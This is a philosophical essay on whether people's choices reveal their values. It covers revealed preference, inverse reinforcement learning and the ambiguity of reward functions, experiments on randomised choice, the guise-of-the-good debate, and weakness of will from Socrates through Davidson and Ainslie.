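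Another objection, from the American philosopher Daniel Hausman, is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose that the bowl contains wax fruit and a guest takes a wax apple, believing it to be real. She does not prefer chewing wax to eating nothing. To infer her preference from her choice, we have to know what she believed she was taking, which is a fact about her mind. Hausman concluded that preferences are comparative evaluations, not patterns of choice, and that they explain choices together with beliefs.

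Johanna Thoma, another philosopher of economics, replied in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She accepted that an economist has to describe the options as the agent sees them, which brings in some facts about the mind, but she held that the preferences themselves can still be treated as behavioural. On this view, the guest chose "a real apple, as she believed", and her preference is still a pattern in choices between options of that kind. I find no contradiction in this position, but it arguably gives up on reading preferences off behaviour alone and makes the rule for describing options even more important.

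Anderson (2016) takes a position between these in *Practical Reason and the Economic Account of Choice*. He treats a preference as a mental state, the desire to have one outcome instead of another, and he accepts the economists' axiom of completeness, on which an agent faced with any two options can prefer one or be indifferent. He also derives values from preferences, reversing the usual order of explanation. If he is right, an agent's values may match her choices perfectly without being their source.

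### One behaviour, three agents

Computer scientists face Samuelson's problem when they try to infer a person's goals from her behaviour so that a machine can pursue them. They call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning, and they usually represent goals by a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, or come close with some random error. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines what happens without that assumption.

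Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. Behaviour is a policy π, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner and that reward function together fit the policy. The proof takes one line, since for any π, some planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

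Three pairs show how bad the ambiguity is. Applied to the dinner guest, who leaves a single apple and takes one of two, they are:

| Agent | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for what she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | takes the action with the lowest reward |
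| Without a goal | 0 for everything | follows the rule "leave one, take one of two" regardless of reward |

All three pairs produce the same behavior at every dinner. Watching more dinners cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the observer already knew what the agent would do in every situation. Asking the guest is not enough either, because her answer is another action, and we can extend each pair to produce it.

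When too many hypotheses fit the data, scientists normally prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A short program can build each of the three pairs from the policy, so in any reasonable programming language they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in any sensible account of a person also produces an account that is about as simple but attributes the opposite goals to her.

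They also argued that sensible accounts are more complex than the three degenerate ones, because they have to specify many biases. They would have to record, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is the weakest step, and they presented it as a conjecture. It faces two objections, neither of which affects the reversal of signs. First, an account can be very complex and still be the shortest way of generating behaviour as complex as a human being's. Second, a similar argument would also seem to show that simplicity cannot help physicists separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe.

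The result shows that an observer who infers people's goals from their behaviour must make assumptions about how people turn goals into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions, and inferred that human beings must share some, since they often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational. Samuelson assumed that people choose what they prefer. As Armstrong and Mindermann remark, this is often an acceptable approximation, but someone who fails to reach an achievable goal need not have wanted to fail. The result does not show that people have no goals, or that we cannot predict them. To predict whether the guest will take the apple, we need not decide among the three agents.

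*Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, compares ascribing preferences to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we treat something as a rational agent to predict it. But according to the post, we adopt the preference stance to work out what people want so that we can satisfy it.

Researchers have since treated the result as a constraint. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it for the point that behaviour underdetermines rewards without a correct model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and adds that the inference can be very brittle if the model is wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines how the remaining ambiguity depends on the model, especially on how the agent discounts later rewards. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from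 Behaviour* (2025) extends the question from an agent's goals to its beliefs about the world, and examines which actions remain possible given what an observer cannot determine about those beliefs.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that if any utility function is allowed, anything counts as an agent, because whatever a thing does is a best response to a constant utility function. Such a description makes no false predictions only because it makes no "non-vacuous predictions". For non-trivial agency, they also require that behaviour differ between at least two contexts.

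Inference can still work well once the assumptions are in place. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The researchers had to assume that drivers were roughly trying to reach their destinations by routes they liked, which few people would dispute but which the trip data alone could not establish.

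### The same question three times

A fixed utility function selects the same option from the same menu every time, unless two options tie. Real people are less regular. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually reconcile the two by supposing that an observer sees only part of what the chooser responds to. With a standard assumption about the unseen part, the probability of choosing option a is

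P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b))

where Q is the value of an option, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over everything on the menu. If one of two options is better by one unit, the agent takes it about 73 per cent of the time. Each choice may still follow from the agent's preferences at that moment, and only the observer has to speak of probabilities.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) tested this explanation in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. They asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between lotteries that paid out according to the roll of a four-sided die. In one part of the experiment, they repeated the same questions at long intervals without warning. In another, the students answered each question three times in a row and knew that they would. Payment depended on one randomly selected answer from the two parts.

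Ninety per cent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent did when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all of these changes were on questions where neither option was obviously better. Hardly anyone switched between a certain 85 tokens and a lottery paying 12, 14, 16 or 96. Many switched between a lottery that paid 38 tokens on three faces of a four-sided die and 77 on the fourth, and one that paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

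The students' tastes probably did not change and change back within seconds. They took a median of seven seconds over a hard question the first time and two seconds for each repetition, which is about how long it takes to move a mouse, so they were probably not thinking it through again. Agranov and Ortoleva admit that their data cannot rule out preferences changing at random with every question, but they think it more likely that most of the students varied their answers on purpose. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79 per cent of those who had switched during the consecutive repetitions said that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge their bets. But as Davidson warned, people can be wrong about their reasons, and some students may have come up with a reason only because they were asked for one.

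Better evidence comes from a coin. On some questions, the students could pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin choose between the lotteries, and 29 per cent did so at least once. Under expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, nobody should. If p and q are the two lotteries, then

½u(p) + ½u(q) ≤ max{u(p), u(q)}

so the coin is never better than simply taking the better lottery, and the fee makes it worse. Indifference would explain switching, but not paying to switch. In Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Ranges of Randomization*, most subjects chose to randomise in most questions, and did so over very large ranges of values, whereas an exact tie should vanish as soon as one option improves a little.

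Defenders of utility maximisation can respond by allowing people to value the mixture itself. In one such model, the agent has several utility functions and judges each lottery by whichever function rates it lowest. Suppose one function values lottery p at 50 tokens and lottery q at 30, and another does the reverse. She rates both at 30. If a mixture is worth about 40 on either function, she will prefer it to both. This redescribes her options as blends of lotteries rather than single lotteries, but it has testable implications. Some people should pay for a coin flip to decide between lotteries, and those who switch their answers when a choice is repeated should also tend to violate expected utility theory in Maurice Allais's choice problems. The correlation between switching and these violations was positive but small, at 0.22 for repetitions in a row.

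A taste for randomising would not explain the 23 per cent of students who switched only when the repetitions were far apart. Their switching fits changing tastes or ordinary mistakes. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) surveys similar findings about lotteries, delayed payments and sharing money with others, and also connects the evidence with incomplete preferences. On that explanation, some people randomise because they have no ranking of the two options, so their choices cannot reveal one.

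Even where the taste is real, it explains the mixture better than it explains each answer. Suppose a student wants to spread her three answers, and chooses lottery p, then q, then p. Her wish to hedge explains why she chose both lotteries, but not why q came second. If she pays for the coin instead, her values may fully explain the payment, but the coin determines whether she gets p or q.

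## Whether every intentional action aims at something seen as good

The guise of the good is the thesis that an agent sees whatever she does intentionally as good in some way. This view is much older than the practice of inferring preferences from choices, which can leave open whether the chooser saw anything good in what she chose. It is the main philosophical argument that choosing requires values, and it is much stronger than the claim that everyone who acts has a motive. Watson's squash player has a motive for hitting his opponent whatever he thinks of hitting people, but if the guise of the good is true, he could not hit his opponent intentionally unless something about doing so seemed good to him.

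### The old formula and its medieval critics

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates claims that every soul pursues the good and does everything for its sake. In other dialogues he concludes that nobody does wrong willingly. Aristotle left more room for mistakes, and held that the object of desire is either the good or the apparent good. Thomas Aquinas adopted this view in the thirteenth century. Willows (2022) argues in *Good, Actually* that for Aristotle and Aquinas the view was mainly metaphysical, and that modern writers have reduced it to a claim about intentions and moral action. Immanuel Kant later quoted it as an "old formula of the schools" that we desire things only under the guise of the good and avoid them only under the guise of the bad. Tenenbaum reports in *The Guise of the Good* that Kant thought the formula beyond doubt, at least for what people will under the guidance of reason.

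Two Franciscans had already dissented. Around 1300, John Duns Scotus argued that the will can hold back from willing happiness even when the intellect presents it as the greatest good. William of Ockham, a generation younger, went further and held that a person can will something bad under the description of being bad. He noted that the formula is trivially true if "good" means whatever somebody wills. But if "good" means honourable, useful or pleasant, he thought that people can will things they believe to be none of these. Hobbes later came close to the trivial reading when he wrote that people call good whatever they desire.

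### The argument from intelligibility

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe revived the thesis in *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", meant as a request for the agent's reason, applies to it. Suppose a man says that he wants a saucer of mud, that he doesn't want it for anything, and that there is nothing nice about it. We would not understand him. Anscombe thought that questions about what someone wants a thing for come to an end only when he mentions something that makes it desirable. In Tenenbaum's example, a man at a pump explains that he is pumping so that the water will flow a mile further south, and we ask why he wants that. If he answers that the water will reach children who have no clean water, nobody needs to ask again.

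One can set out the argument like this:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason can make sense of what she is doing.
2. She can make sense of it only if she sees something good in it.
3. So anyone who acts for a reason sees something good in what she does.

The American philosopher Warren Quinn supported the second premise by imagining a man who turns on every radio he comes across. The man does not want to hear music or the news, or to achieve anything else, but is simply disposed to turn radios on. Quinn argued that this disposition gives him no reason to turn on a radio, although it moves him as reliably as any desire. If Quinn is right, acting on a reason requires more than being disposed to act. It might also require seeing something good in the action, which the man does not.

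But the man with the radios also lacks an aim, which may be what makes him so puzzling. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, says that what is most conspicuously missing is any idea of what turning on the radios would accomplish. Suppose the man did have an aim, such as filling the house with voices. We might still wonder what he sees in that, but it would be much less clear that he has no reason for turning them on. Quinn's example therefore supports the claim that acting for a reason requires an aim better than it supports the claim that the aim must seem good.

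Boswell also discusses the real case of a man called Dave, who saw a car approaching late one night and thought that he should kneel in the road in front of it. This seemed to him to make perfect sense, so he knelt. The driver stopped just in time and demanded to know what he was doing. Dave had no idea, and he still had none twenty-five years later. In one way the act had seemed right to him, but he could not name anything that made it right. Boswell takes this as evidence that a bare impression that an act is good does not make it intelligible to the agent, who must also see some particular good in it.

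The argument has a gap even if both premises are true, because it covers only what people do for a reason. Kirwin notes in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* that Anscombe accepted "no particular reason" as an answer to her question. That answer would be strange from someone spreading all their green books over the roof, which was one of her examples, but perfectly normal from someone brushing their fingers along a wall. Reid's small daily actions without a motive look much more like brushing a wall.

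### Aiming at the good as belief aims at the truth

Tenenbaum also compares action to belief. To believe that it is raining is to take that to be true, and a false belief fails by a standard that applies to it simply because it is a belief. This helps explain why it would be odd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Defenders of the thesis argue that, similarly, to do something intentionally is to take doing it to be good, and an act that is in fact bad fails as an action.

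The analogy also suggests a reply to the case of the squash player. If desires are appearances of goodness, hitting the opponent can still appear good to a player who knows it isn't, just as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Intentions would then correspond to beliefs. This explains a player who wants to hit his opponent but holds back. As Tenenbaum admits, it does not yet explain one who swings the racquet, because he also acts on the appearance.

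Defenders of the guise of the good disagree about what it is to see something as good. The legal and moral philosopher Joseph Raz thought that the agent acts on a belief that there is some good in the action. Tenenbaum prefers to say that intending something is a way of taking it to be good, just as believing something is a way of taking it to be true. Taking something to be true cannot always require a further belief that it is true, because that belief would require another, and so on endlessly. Tenenbaum therefore suggests that taking something to be good may not require a belief about goodness either.

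Tenenbaum's version accounts more easily for small children, who want and do things before they have any concept of the good. It also allows someone to intend an act while believing it is bad, because the belief and the intention are different attitudes. But it comes close to Ockham's harmless reading. If taking an act to be good is just intending it, then everyone who intends an act trivially takes it to be good. Tenenbaum can answer that intentions, unlike mere pushes toward action, succeed or fail according to whether what the agent intends really is good. He then needs to give a reason to think that intentions have this standard. Boswell also objects that if "good" appears nowhere in the content of the agent's thoughts, it is hard to see how she could have access to the good that is supposed to guide her, or how that good could make her action intelligible to her.

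### Velleman's attack

In *The Guise of the Good* (1992), the American philosopher David Velleman complained that the agent in most philosophy of action is "a square" who never does anything without seeing some value in it. He asked how anyone came to treat desires as value judgements, and described two accounts of a man who looks at his watch. On the first, the man looks because he wants to know the time and believes that looking will tell him, and this desire and belief cause his action. On the second, he grasps something that justifies looking and is guided by its justifying force. The thought "I know the time" does not justify looking by itself, since someone who hated knowing the time could have the same thought and ignore his watch. Davidson combined the two accounts by expressing the desire as an evaluation. In his example, a cook who wants to improve a stew reasons from "It is desirable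 to improve the taste of the stew" to adding sage. Velleman objected that children want things long before they have the concept of the desirable, and that adults teach them this concept partly by disciplining the wants they already have.

Velleman then considered a weaker sense in which people regard what they want as good. Anscombe had compared thought to an inventory and desire to a shopping list. An inventory should match what is on the shelves, whereas the shopper should make the shelves match the list. To want something is to represent it as something to bring about, and Velleman had no objection to calling this "regarding it as good", but it does not amount to a judgement. Someone daydreaming about owning a castle represents it as true that she owns one, but she learns nothing from this about what she owns. Her belief that she owns a flat is different because evidence regulates it.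 Desires would be value judgements only if something regulated them in a comparable way, so that people tended to want what was really worth bringing about.

To find what regulates desire, Velleman compared it with wishing and hoping. A woman can wish that she had been born in another century and hope that a parcel has already arrived, but she can desire only what seems possible and still to come. He concluded that desire aims at the attainable, though he called this a hypothesis. He saw no comparable evidence that desire aims at the good.

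Finally, Velleman appealed to perverse desires. People in a self-destructive mood want things because they are harmful. Nobody can believe something because it is false, or believe the proposition "I am five inches taller than I really am". If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, he argued, wanting something under the description "bad" should be equally impossible.

The step about attainability is the weaker of the last two, because desires could track both what is attainable and what is good. Gregory (2013), in *The Guise of Reasons*, offers some evidence that they track something like the good: no amount of money could make you want to eat a saucer of mud, just as no amount could make you believe that grass is blue. But this evidence is not very strong, since an offer of money can't make you itch either, and itches don't aim at anything. So the question depends largely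 on whether people really do want things because they are bad.

### Satan and the broken crockery

Velleman's most famous example is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who cries after his defeat, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe had already discussed this line. She imagined asking Satan what the good of evil was, and suggested that he might condemn goodness as slavish and inglorious. The good of making evil his good would then be his "intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". Velleman found this Satan "rather sappy", because if he rejects goodness only for the sake of liberty and glory, he still loves the good and has merely changed his mind about where to find it. Kirwin answers that people who have spent much time with someone who ruthlessly pursues his own liberty and glory probably wouldn't call him sappy.

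Gregory makes a more serious criticism of Anscombe's reply. Most decent people also think liberty is worth having, so on her account they seem to differ from Satan only in how much weight they give it. Raz suggested instead that Satan is an inverted ordinary agent, whose value judgements guide him very precisely in the wrong direction. Gregory objects that this gives up the analogy with belief, since nobody is an inverted believer who collects falsehoods. In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz says that Satan might be acting for the reason that his act is bad, or might be moved by features that make it bad without taking its badness as a reason. Raz defends the guise of the good and tries to explain away its apparent conflict with such actions.

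Tenenbaum points out that Milton's Satan shows no taste for foul food, badly played music or tedious work, although all of these are bad. If badness as such attracted him, they should attract him at least a little. This suggests that he is after moral evil in particular, which he could easily find good in some other way. I think this weakens the example considerably, and in any case, the fact that Milton wrote the line doesn't settle whether anyone could live by it.

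Velleman's other example is closer to ordinary life. A man has suffered such a terrible disappointment that every attempt to improve his situation now seems absurd to him. He draws the curtains, refuses invitations and smashes some crockery. He smashes it because doing so is utterly worthless, and if it seemed good for someone in his state, he would avoid it for that reason. Unlike the perverse desires, this case concerns the man's reason for acting, so it is also a problem for philosophers who accept that desires can be perverse but think that reasons must present an act as good.

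A defender could say that the man finds it fitting to do something worthless in a worthless world. Velleman comes close to saying this. He allows that an agent who acts for reasons must care about doing "what makes sense", and thinks that in despair, doing what is bad makes sense. Kirwin calls this the guise of the normative, meaning that agents must see their actions as in some way justified, and thinks it keeps most of the spirit of the old thesis. Gregory has a similar view, on which people want to do only what they believe they have some reason to do. This version also covers people who act on duty without expecting any good to come of it. In Raz's example, a miner votes against closing a pit that he knows will close anyway, and says he does so on principle.

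This change matters a great deal for the universality claim. If the despairing man sees his act as fitting but in no way good, his act rests on a judgement about reasons, but not on a value judgement in the ordinary sense. One can stretch "value" to cover whatever he thinks makes sense, but he would not describe himself as acting on his values.

### Spite, rage and play

In a 1979 paper, *Desiring the Bad*, Michael Stocker complained that philosophers thought only the good could attract people. He listed moods such as fury, envy and frustration in which people's aim is to harm someone. The victim need not be the person who offended them. Someone whose day has gone badly may decide to ruin the little that went right.

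Boyle and Lavin (2010), in *Goodness and Desire*, reply that Stocker overlooked what the jilted husband sees as good when he burns his wife's letters. The husband need not think that ashes are good or that anything good will follow. He wants to get even, and people who want to get even see that as good in at least one respect, since the desire to get even is a crude form of the desire for justice. This is convincing about revenge but less so about the man who ruins the rest of his own day. Boyle and Lavin suggest that he acts out a fantasy of revenge on the day, which may fit some people but needs more support than the fact that he ruined it.

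They also argue that examples cannot settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about how to apply the concepts "desire" and "regarding as good", which they use to describe the examples. This point is fair, and it applies equally to the example of the saucer of mud.

In 1991, Rosalind Hursthouse described another group of cases, which she called arational actions: intentional acts that express an emotion and serve no further purpose, such as jumping for joy. A jealous lover might smash a picture of his beloved but see nothing good in having a broken picture. Tenenbaum replies, much as Boyle and Lavin do, that the lover may see something good in the smashing itself. Raz was readier to make exceptions. According to Schueler's review of *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good*, Raz held that actions from sheer rage are not fully intentional. He also restricted the thesis to actions that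 have an intention of their own, which would exclude running a hand through one's hair without thinking. This protects the thesis, but smashing a picture in a rage can seem fully intentional, since people can usually stop themselves and sometimes take care over which picture they smash.

Raz also imagined a bather called Johnny who says that he is a fish and slaps the water with his palm because, he explains, this is what fish do. A defender can say that Johnny values silliness, but Gregory thinks that people do not generally value being silly, and that saying so only to save the thesis would make it trivial. If we infer what people think good from what they want, their value judgements place no real limit on their wants, because we will always attribute judgements that fit. Johnny might admit that splashing was fun, which would be better evidence. But that evidence would depend on his answer,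 and he might just as easily not name anything good about splashing.

### Knowing one's reason without approving of it

In his 2010 paper *Sympathy for the Devil*, Kieran Setiya raised an objection that does not depend on unusual moods. He granted that people who act intentionally can generally say why. But "I am doing this because of that" is a claim about what explains the action. In an example of Kirwin's, a man spends thousands of dollars on new business cards to impress his horrible colleagues. We can say that he is ordering the cards for this reason without thinking it a good one. Setiya argued that the statement has the same logic when the man makes it about himself. So the man could know why he is ordering the cards and think that his reason does nothing to justify it.

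Setiya described a smoker who decides to get through a whole packet tonight because he is giving up at midnight. He knows that this doesn't justify smoking them, and he won't enjoy the cigarettes. His case is harder to reconcile with the guise of the good than that of the woman at the party, who at least expected some pleasure.

Tenenbaum suspects an illegitimate inference from what we can say about other people to what an agent can think about himself. Kirwin illustrates the danger with a parallel argument: people believe many false things, and I am no different from other people, so I should be able to believe something while recognising that it is false. The conclusion doesn't follow. Kirwin does not accuse Setiya of this fallacy, but the parallel shows that Setiya needs more than the premise that people often act for bad reasons.

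Raz replied that for any fully intentional action, something must explain why the agent decided to do it instead of resisting the pull towards it. "She killed him because she was jealous" leaves open whether she acted intentionally, whereas "She killed him to inherit his money" does not. Raz thought that Setiya had no way to tell these two explanations apart. Schueler is not persuaded. A self-hating person might decide to do something on the ground that it will ruin things for her, and she might see that this does not make it worth doing. Anyone who insists that her ground must seem good to her is assuming what Raz had to prove.

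Boyle and Lavin trace the disagreement to the causal theory of action, on which an intentional action is a bodily movement with the right mental causes. If that theory is correct, it is hard to see why one of those causes must be a thought about goodness, so they argue against it. On this theory, someone who goes to the shop intentionally must be moved partly by a desire to go there. If she desires only to end up at the shop, a gale that blew her through the door would satisfy her desire. If she desires to go there intentionally, the theory is circular, because it explains intentional action in terms of intentional action. Boyle and Lavin propose to explain actions by the agent's ends instead, as Aristotle did. Schueler answers that even if we must explain every action by an end, the agent might still consider her end worthless.

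Kirwin takes a middle position. She accepts that Setiya's smoker sees no good in smoking the packet. But she argues that after he gives his reason, we still want to ask him "Why?", and he might ask himself the same question. He can only repeat his reason, as though he were reporting on somebody else. Kirwin concludes that his action is intentional only in a defective sense, and that the guise of the good describes the exemplary cases of intentional action. This may well be the most plausible form of the thesis, but it no longer claims that every intentional action aims at something seen as good. The smoker knows he could flush the cigarettes away. If he sees nothing good in smoking them, he has made a choice that no favourable value judgement supports, however odd his relation to it may be.

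Another objection comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, who remarked in 1985 that going from wanting something to thinking it good takes an "extra step". Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, reconstructs several arguments from this passage. In one of them, a person finds all the value in her life in satisfying a single desire. Suppose she is a chess player who cares only about winning the championship. If she regarded everything she wanted as valuable, she could not want anything else, but surely she can also want a sandwich. A defender might reply that the sandwich merely appears good to her, or that it is good in a very minor way. Orsi argues that none of the standard replies succeeds, and that similar problems arise if the view is restated in terms of reasons instead of goodness. This may be taking the phrase "all the value" too literally, since a player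 who says this about chess probably isn't thinking about things like lunch. The argument's advantage is that it relies on an ordinary desire rather than on cases involving Satan or despair.

### From some good to one choice

Suppose that every one of these objections fails. The woman who took the job in Leeds saw some good in going, and she also saw some good in staying with her friends. Write C(x) for "she chooses x intentionally" and G(x) for "she sees something good in x". The guise of the good is then

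C(x) → G(x)

She sees some good in both going and staying, so the formula allows either choice. It rules out only options in which she sees nothing good, and few people spend much time considering those. The formula also doesn't support the identity claim, which would further require that she choose every option in which she sees some good. She can't do that here, because she can choose only one of the two.

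To get from here to her choice, a defender needs a claim about comparisons. Davidson proposed that if an agent judges it better to do x than y, she wants to do x more than y. Tenenbaum's earlier encyclopedia entry, *Guise of the Good*, describes the two-way version of this principle as a rather strong form of the thesis, because it makes the strength of people's desires exactly match their comparative judgements. Weakness of will is an obvious threat to it, and the arguments from mud and radios don't support it.

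According to *Beyond Rationalism: How Reasons Explain Action*, Raz held that an agent's view of her reasons is normally not enough to explain why she does one thing and not another. He thought that reason informs and constrains the will, which then has its own influence on what she does. The paper agrees that her view of her reasons is not enough, but rejects Raz's inference to an independent will. Raz later weakened the link between intention and value too. In *Intention and value* (2017), he wrote that belief in the value of an action is not an essential part of intending it, although human beings who act with an intention do have such a belief. If he is right, the connection is a fact about human beings, not the necessary connection that the identity claim requires.

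Seeing some good in an act is also much less than having a value-system that favours it, as the smoker at the party illustrates.

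## Acting against one's own values

The smoker at the party lit her cigarette while thinking it would be better to refuse. If she could have refused, her judgement of what was better did not determine her choice. Acts like hers are the basis of the most familiar objection to the universality claim when "values" means value judgements. Philosophers call such acts weak-willed or akratic, from a Greek word for lack of self-control, and Davidson called them incontinent. On his definition, someone acts incontinently in doing x if she does x intentionally, believes she could do y instead, and judges that, all things considered, y would be better.

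Such acts need not involve temptation. In one of Davidson's examples, a man has just relaxed in bed when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He reflects that his teeth are strong and that getting up may spoil his night's sleep, so he judges that it would be better to stay in bed. But he can't shake off the feeling that he ought to brush them, and he wearily gets up, acting against his better judgement as much as the smoker does.

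### Three principles that seem to clash

In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), Davidson set out the problem as three principles, all of which he found self-evident. Slightly reworded, they are:

- **P1.** Suppose an agent believes she is free to do either x or y. If she wants to do x more, then x is what she will do, if she intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** Whoever judges x better than y also wants to do x more than y.
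- **P3.** People sometimes act incontinently.

P1 is close to the old claim that people act on their strongest motive, and P2 links the strength of motives to value judgements. The smoker judges refusing better than smoking, so P2 implies that she wants to refuse more than she wants to smoke. She believes she can do either, so P1 implies that she will refuse if she intentionally does one of them. But she intentionally smokes, so it seems that at least one principle must be rejected.

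Together, P1 and P2 seem to provide the claim about comparing options that the guise of the good lacked. If both are true of every value judgement, nobody ever intentionally takes an option she judges worse than another she believes is open to her. This would be an informative version of the universality claim.

### Denying the cases

Socrates gave up P3. In Plato's *Protagoras* he says that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will continue on a worse one. The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached much the same conclusion in 1952 from the function of value judgements, in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) reconstructs:

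1. The function of value judgements is to guide conduct.
2. A judgement has this function only if an answer follows logically from it when the agent asks what to do.
3. Only a command to oneself, such as "Let me refuse", answers that question.
4. Anyone who sincerely assents to a command to herself carries it out, if the time has come and she is able to.

It follows that the smoker either could not refuse or did not really judge that she ought to. Hare's example of inability was Medea, who he thought was powerless against her emotions. In other cases, he thought, people use "ought" in inverted commas, to report what respectable people would say.

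Both things happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described a college dinner where an ice-cream dessert is cut into one segment per person. In his example, Austin is tempted to take two segments and does, without snatching them or wolfing them down. The principles he goes against may well be his own.

Step 4 is the weakest part of Hare's argument, because a man can tell himself to get up, mean it, and still be in bed ten minutes later. Hare called the step a tautology, and it is true if "sincerely" means "in such a way that one then obeys", but that definition makes what someone judges depend on what they do. This applies revealed preference to morals, and Hare did say that the surest way to learn a man's moral principles was to study his actions.

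Hare thought the only alternative was to treat "this is the best thing to do" like "this is the roundest stone nearby", so that doing something else would be no odder than picking up a different stone. However, a judgement can have the function of guiding conduct without always succeeding, just as smoke alarms have the function of going off when there is smoke, even though some fail.

### Davidson's two kinds of judgement

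Davidson kept all three principles and argued that they do not conflict. P2 is about the plain judgement that x is better than y. The incontinent agent judges that y is better *all things considered*, which Davidson took to be a judgement of a different logical form.

He compared it to forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky at night makes it unlikely. On an evening with both, nobody can conclude from the barometer alone that it will almost certainly rain, because the sky would equally well support the opposite conclusion. Each piece of evidence supports a forecast, but we cannot detach the forecast from the evidence. Davidson thought that reasons for acting work in the same way. Write pf(x > y, r) for "reason r favours x over y". The smoker then holds

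pf(smoke > refuse, smoking will be pleasant)

pf(refuse > smoke, smoking is bad for her)

pf(refuse > smoke, e)

where e is everything that she considers relevant. These judgements are consistent, and none of them entails the unconditional judgement that refusing is better. She can hold all three without taking that last step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to Hercule Poirot, who may admit that all the evidence he has seen points to Colonel Mustard and still not conclude that Mustard is guilty.

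On this account, the smoker is irrational but does not contradict herself. She violates Davidson's principle of continence, which requires people to do whatever they judge best given all the available relevant reasons. She has a reason to smoke but, in her own judgment, no adequate reason to smoke rather than refuse, so she can't fully make sense of what she is doing. According to *Davidson on Actions*, a thesis on his theory, Davidson held that a strong desire causes such a lapse without justifying it, and he explained how one person can be inconsistent in this way by supposing that the mind is partitioned.

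Many philosophers think Davidson left out the central cases. In 1979 the American philosopher Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how Sam can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has not drawn the unconditional conclusion that abstaining is best, but Sam doesn't seem to be waiting for more evidence.

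A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that Davidson's account treats unconditional judgements as equivalent to intentions. This explains why he could not allow for a case like Sam's. If Sam intends to drink, he has judged unconditionally in favour of drinking, whatever he tells his friend. But the equivalence also makes the surviving version of the universality claim nearly empty. The claim that people always do what they unconditionally judge better means little more than that they do what they intend, and it no longer takes account of Sam's own opinion of his drinking.

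### Judging better without wanting more

Other philosophers reject P2. Michael Stocker argued that mood, energy and interest affect whether people are motivated to do what they judge good. Alfred Mele holds that a want can be stronger or weaker than the agent's evaluation of its object warrants, for instance because a reward is close.

The American psychiatrist George Ainslie developed an account of how closeness might have this effect. He argued that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, which one can write as

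V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, V is its present pull and k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day, that the pleasure of the cigarette is worth 5, and that two days after the party the smoker would get a satisfaction worth 10 from having refused. Ten days before the party, the cigarette has a pull of 5/11, or about 0.45, and the satisfaction has a pull of 10/13, or about 0.77. When her friend offers the cigarette, the figures are 5 and about 3.3. If she discounted both rewards by a fixed percentage per day, their order would never change.

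Whether this refutes P2 depends on whether her judgement changes along with her desire. If it does, then at the party she thinks that smoking is better and has merely changed her mind. If she still judges the later satisfaction to be worth twice as much, then she has a stronger desire for the option she judges worse. Both cases presumably occur.

Rejecting P2 is risky because an agent whose desire conflicts wildly with her judgement may seem to be controlled by an alien force, in which case she arguably made no choice. A defender of the universality claim could therefore reply that weak-willed acts may not be choices. Tamar Schapiro, a contemporary Kantian philosopher, has argued that people who give in to inclination in this way give up their role as deliberators, and arguably do not act at all. But the smoker walks to the balcony, asks for a light and shields the match from the wind. She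 is selecting means to an end, and she knows that she could hand the cigarette back.

Watson, too, doubted that an irresistible force distinguishes compulsion from weakness. According to Perring's review of *Agency and Answerability*, a collection of Watson's essays, he argued that none of the standard examples of compulsion involves a strictly irresistible desire. He thought that calling someone weak means saying she showed less self-control than we can reasonably expect of people. If so, calling an act weak-willed is partly a judgement about the agent, and measuring her craving could not by itself settle whether the description fits.

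### Watson's two systems

In *Free Agency*, Watson explained how someone can fail to do what she most wants to do. "What she most wants" can mean what she desires most strongly or what she values most. He traced this ambiguity to two pictures of reason. For David Hume, reason works out how to satisfy desires that come from somewhere else. For Plato, reason is itself a source of motivation, because to think something good is to want it. Watson agreed with Plato that valuing something brings some motivation with it, but held that appetites and emotions arise independently and can outweigh that motivation.

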